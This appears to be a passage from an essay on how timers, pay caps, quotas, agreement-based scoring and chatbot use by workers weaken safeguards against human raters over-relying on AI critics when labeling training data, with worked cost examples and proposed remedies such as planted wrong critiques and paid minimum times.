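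Swaroop and colleagues found experimental evidence that timers increase over-reliance on AI. Their participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens using sets of logical rules. Some saw an AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, some answered before seeing them, some had no AI, and some got a mixture. In an experiment with 316 people, some participants worked under two on-screen timers, one for the whole session and one for each puzzle. Among them, people who saw the AI's recommendation immediately were faster and over-relied more than people in the other conditions. The researchers found no such difference among participants without timers.

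So a deadline makes answering first a more useful safeguard but leaves less time for it. The effect of time pressure may also outlast the deadline. In an experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and those who had worked under a timer behaved much the same after it was removed. A vendor that relaxes a deadline may therefore not get careful work back immediately, though a 20-minute experiment with a task about aliens is weak evidence about months of paid rating.

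The same research is relevant to guarding only some comparisons. Without timers, people who got immediate AI advice on only some puzzles over-relied on it more than people who always got it. Under time pressure, this difference was not significant. Swaroop and colleagues think the pressure had already raised over-reliance, so giving immediate advice on only some puzzles had less room to raise it further.

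Google disputed part of the 2023 account. It denied that an automated system flagged workers for exceeding time targets, and said its suppliers determined pay, hours and tasks. It also told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. Three minutes could be enough to judge the tone of a short answer, but the guidelines also asked raters to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, which is harder to do quickly.

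### Pay caps and quotas

A timer does more harm when raters aren't paid for the extra time they take. A worker at the vendor Telus told CWA that raters had five minutes to review each YouTube video, though a video could last three hours. Someone who took ten minutes would get paid for five. That would halve the $14 hourly wage that other Telus workers reported, to $7.

A rater on such a contract nominally earns an hourly wage, but past the limit the pay works like a fixed price per task. In the earlier illustration, a rater on $30 an hour earns $1.25 for a 2.5-minute comparison. If the vendor adds the 90-second safeguard and keeps paying $1.25, a rater who follows it earns $18.75 an hour, while one who finds a way around it still earns $30. The vendor would have to pay $2 a label for raters who follow the safeguard to earn $30 an hour again.

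A rater can fake a first answer with a random click. An enforced wait is harder to evade, but at a fixed price per comparison, the rater isn't paid for the extra time. Waiting thirty seconds on each comparison would cut the same rater's earnings from $30 to $25 an hour.

A former worker on the labeling platform Outlier said that certain tasks expired after an hour and then paid nothing. A rater with one source still unread at minute 55 would have to risk an hour's pay to open it. The worker also described a two-hour task to get an AI to misbehave. Anyone who hadn't succeeded by the deadline earned nothing, so pay depended partly on how the AI responded.

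Daily quotas work differently, because a rater can save time on one comparison and spend it on another. Suppose a rater works seven hours and must complete 140 comparisons. At 2.5 minutes each, the comparisons take 350 minutes, which leaves 70 minutes, enough for a 90-second safeguard on about 47 comparisons, or one in three.

The rater then decides which comparisons to check carefully. This might work reasonably well if raters could tell which critiques were doubtful, but the most dangerous wrong critiques look sound. Competing critiques are an especially easy safeguard to skip, since a rater can read only one side before choosing and the record will look the same as if they had read both.

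The documented accounts of pressure for volume are less precise than this example. Alba reports that Accenture's workers on Bard had to file as many creative responses as possible each day, but they were writing answers, not rating them. The former Outlier worker recalled that managers responded to disputed scores by calling the work "a numbers game" and telling people to complete more tasks. Another contractor told CWA that the person in charge of rating projects for Google warned workers to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the firm hadn't yet secured the project. Neither of these two workers gave a daily number.

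### Scoring raters by agreement

A vendor usually doesn't know the right answer to a comparison, so it may judge raters by how often they agree with each other. If most raters follow the AI critic, this measure penalizes those who catch its mistakes.

In the earlier example, the critic is wrong on 20% of comparisons and raters follow it 90% of the time. A rater who always copies the critic will agree with a random colleague 90% of the time. A rater with perfect judgment will agree 90% of the time when the critic is right but only 10% of the time when it is wrong, or 74% overall. The vendor would score the perfect rater 16 points lower on agreement than the one who copies the critic.

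Agreement scoring can therefore undo a safeguard even after it has worked. A rater may open the manual, find that the critic's crash report is false, and still submit the critic's verdict because colleagues probably submitted it too.

It's uncertain how often this happens. Of the workers CWA surveyed, 86% found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear, so many may not know what their score measures. A GlobalLogic worker reported having to reach 97% accuracy, which would be sensible if the firm compared labels with reliable answers but harmful if it compared them with other raters' labels. A former Outlier worker with business expertise complained that a non-expert had marked down their answer.

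The penalties give raters good reason to be cautious. About 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of them were not paid while suspended. When raters don't know why suspensions happen, the safest strategy may be to work at the expected speed and give the expected answer.

### Limits on skipping

An evidence check works only if the rater understands the evidence. GlobalLogic's guidelines used to tell raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024 new instructions told them not to skip prompts that required specialized knowledge, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on internal guidance seen by TechCrunch. Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing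 or if the prompt contained harmful content that required a consent form.

Google replied that raters assess style and format as well as content, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help measure how well its systems work. It also argued that the change needn't make Gemini less accurate, since raters would judge only what they understood. Someone with no medical knowledge can still tell whether a medical answer is badly formatted.

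This defense is plausible if Google collects separate ratings for separate qualities and uses the raters' notes. It is weaker when raters make a single choice between A and B, because that choice combines the parts they understand with the parts they don't. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to increase accuracy by passing the task to someone better qualified.

An evidence check could even make matters worse for a rater without the right knowledge. In the Python example, a rater who can't read code might open the manual, find that commonpath does fail on some paths, and take this as proof that the false crash report is right.

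In the CWA survey, more than 60% of raters also skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the expected time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping a task or passing it on may protect the label if the task reaches someone with more time or knowledge. But if the task returns to a common queue, careful raters may keep declining it until it reaches someone willing to accept the critic's verdict and move on.

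### Letting an AI do the checking

Cost pressure can also lead raters to ask an AI instead of checking the evidence themselves. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said that when raters didn't know something, they had instructions to ask Gemini rather than do their own research. He said the aim was to finish in five minutes and collect as many data points as possible. CWA quotes his account from an interview with the media organization More Perfect Union.

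Asking Gemini about an answer that Gemini wrote is a poor way to find errors in the answer, since the model may repeat the same mistake. Using a different model is somewhat safer, but Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet and Gemini share errors even though they come from different developers. In either case, the rater can meet the evidence check's requirement to consult something beyond the critique without seeing any independent evidence.

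Some workers use chatbots without permission. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 reported seeing answers written with AI. The true figure could be higher, because researchers with more than five years' experience reported such answers more often (60%). Some reports could also be false alarms, since many researchers relied on writing style to identify AI use. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

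The survey suggests that asking raters to write down their reasons is a less reliable safeguard than it used to be, because a rater can accept the critic's verdict and have a chatbot write a sensible justification. The survey concerned written answers, so it doesn't show how often raters let a chatbot choose between A and B. That would be harder to detect, because a click has no writing style to check.

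Having raters answer before they see the critique can fail too, because a rater may get the first verdict from a chatbot. The critique then becomes a second AI opinion, and the record falsely shows that a person judged independently. When many raters use the same chatbot, they may also repeat its errors. Among the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 32% said high similarity between workers' answers was one of the signs.

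Unusually fast work was another sign, mentioned by 64%. This sign is less useful when a vendor rewards speed, because honest raters also hurry. Of the researchers who had expected AI use and taken precautions, about two-thirds gave warnings and about a third disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues note that warnings may give people the idea of using AI, and that technical barriers work only if evading them is more trouble than using AI is worth.

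A developer can save more by replacing raters with an AI judge, and a safeguard makes this more tempting by raising the price of a human label, from $1.25 to $2 in the earlier illustration. If an AI judge costs almost nothing, the saving from each replacement rises by 60%. This calculation leaves out the value of a human verdict that doesn't depend on the critic. Without any such verdicts, the developer loses one of the few ways to discover that the critic is wrong, and the AI judge may make the same mistakes.

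Some raters already see signs of this shift. One contractor on Google projects told CWA about rating AI tasks that were themselves about rating AI tasks. Such tasks could help train AI judges. The contractor concluded that people want AI to do as much as possible so they can pay fewer workers.

### Does better pay solve the problem?

Some labeling pays well. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, sometimes for hundreds of dollars an hour. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Biology PhDs received $100 an hour to answer research questions that took about two hours each, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

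When a firm pays $200 for an answer that takes two hours of thought, that is evidence against the idea that developers always buy the cheapest and fastest labels. At that rate, an extra ten minutes to check sources would add about $17, or 8%.

But advertised pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's compilation of listings open to US residents, lists platforms' median advertised rates in law, medicine and finance as ranging from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI in December 2026. The gap may partly reflect different jobs, and the rates don't show how many hours of work people get. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 per contractor, which could be one well-paid hour or a full day at a modest wage.

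Higher pay also makes each minute of a safeguard more expensive.

| Work | Hourly rate | Cost of a 90-second safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Data workers surveyed by CWA | $15 (median) | $0.38 |
| Law, medicine and finance, lowest-paying platform (AITraining.jobs) | $24 | $0.60 |
| Biology questions (The Information) | $100 | $2.50 |
| Law, medicine and finance, highest-paying platform (AITraining.jobs) | $300 | $7.50 |
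| Attorneys (PYMNTS) | $400 | $10.00 |

Experts may need the safeguard less, because they can catch more of the critic's errors themselves, but a wrong label on specialized work may do more harm. Whether the safeguard is worthwhile therefore depends on more than the wage, but a manager who wants to cut costs saves more by dropping it when wages are high.

Better pay is not always secure either. In *Short Changed*, Wilkins reports that companies such as Mercor have ended thousands of workers' contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates. The journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed dozens of AI trainers for The Verge, found that earning decent money depended partly on each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics", as Longreads quotes him. These workers have some of the same reasons to hurry as raters paid $15 an hour.

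### Which protections survive a tight budget?

Paying raters by the hour removes the direct penalty for slow, careful labeling if the pay covers all the time they spend. In the illustration, a developer buying 15,000 labels with the safeguard would pay $30,000 for the full four minutes per label, compared with $18,750 if the vendor paid for only 2.5 minutes. Raters currently absorb the $11,250 difference as unpaid work whenever a firm adds a step without raising the price per label.

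Hourly pay alone doesn't keep raters from hurrying. Most of the people CWA surveyed were hourly employees, and many still had time targets. Someone who fears losing the job will hurry even if the next five minutes are paid. Vendors also have a legitimate reason to monitor time, since hourly pay gives raters little incentive to finish. One compromise is to review weekly average times but set no limit on individual comparisons, so that a rater can spend ten minutes on a difficult one.

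Planting critiques known to be wrong is the cheapest way to find out whether a safeguard still works. A developer who includes 200 of them among a month's comparisons, at four minutes each, uses about 13 rater-hours, or 1.3% of a 1,000-hour budget. At $30 an hour, that costs $400, plus the work of writing the critiques. The measured rate of over-reliance would be accurate to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to detect a rise from 48% to 64%, the rates with forcing steps and with ordinary designs in the meal experiment.

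The planted critiques have to look like ordinary ones, and the developer should include some that are known to be right so that raters can't score perfectly by rejecting everything. Planted critiques also work better for judging a project than an individual rater. With 20 of them, one rater's over-reliance rate has a margin of error of about 22 points, which is too wide to justify a suspension. Some vendors already have a way to do this. A Telus worker told CWA that the company scores raters every week with quality-control tasks, and adding wrong critiques to such tasks would reward raters for catching errors instead of agreeing with colleagues.

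Logging which sources raters open takes none of their time. If the share of comparisons with an opened source fell from 60% to 20% after the developer shortened the deadline, the developer would know that raters had mostly stopped checking the evidence. A high share is weaker evidence that they are checking, because a rater can open a page and close it unread, and is more likely to do so if pay depends on the log. The log is therefore more useful for spotting problems in a project than for judging individual raters.

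Workers may also reasonably object to more surveillance. In 2024, Google Help contractors at Accenture won a union contract that prohibits software for monitoring keystrokes and mouse movements. Recording whether someone opened a source is less intrusive, but a vendor would need to explain the difference and limit how managers use the records. In a national survey by the research group Equitable Growth (2026), about 38% of US union members said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. These provisions most often required employers to tell workers about the tools. Few gave workers access to the data, which raters would need to challenge a claim that they had skipped a check.

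A contract can also fix a minimum paid time for each kind of comparison. CWA's list of the Accenture agreement's main terms includes remote work, severance and notice of layoffs, but no such minimum. The minimum may be most useful in the contract between the developer and the vendor. If vendors compete on price per label, one that allows four minutes for a safeguard can lose the work to one that allows two and a half. A developer who requires every bidder to pay for four minutes removes that advantage. The minimum should apply to pay rather than time on the screen, since a compulsory four minutes would give raters another wait on easy comparisons.
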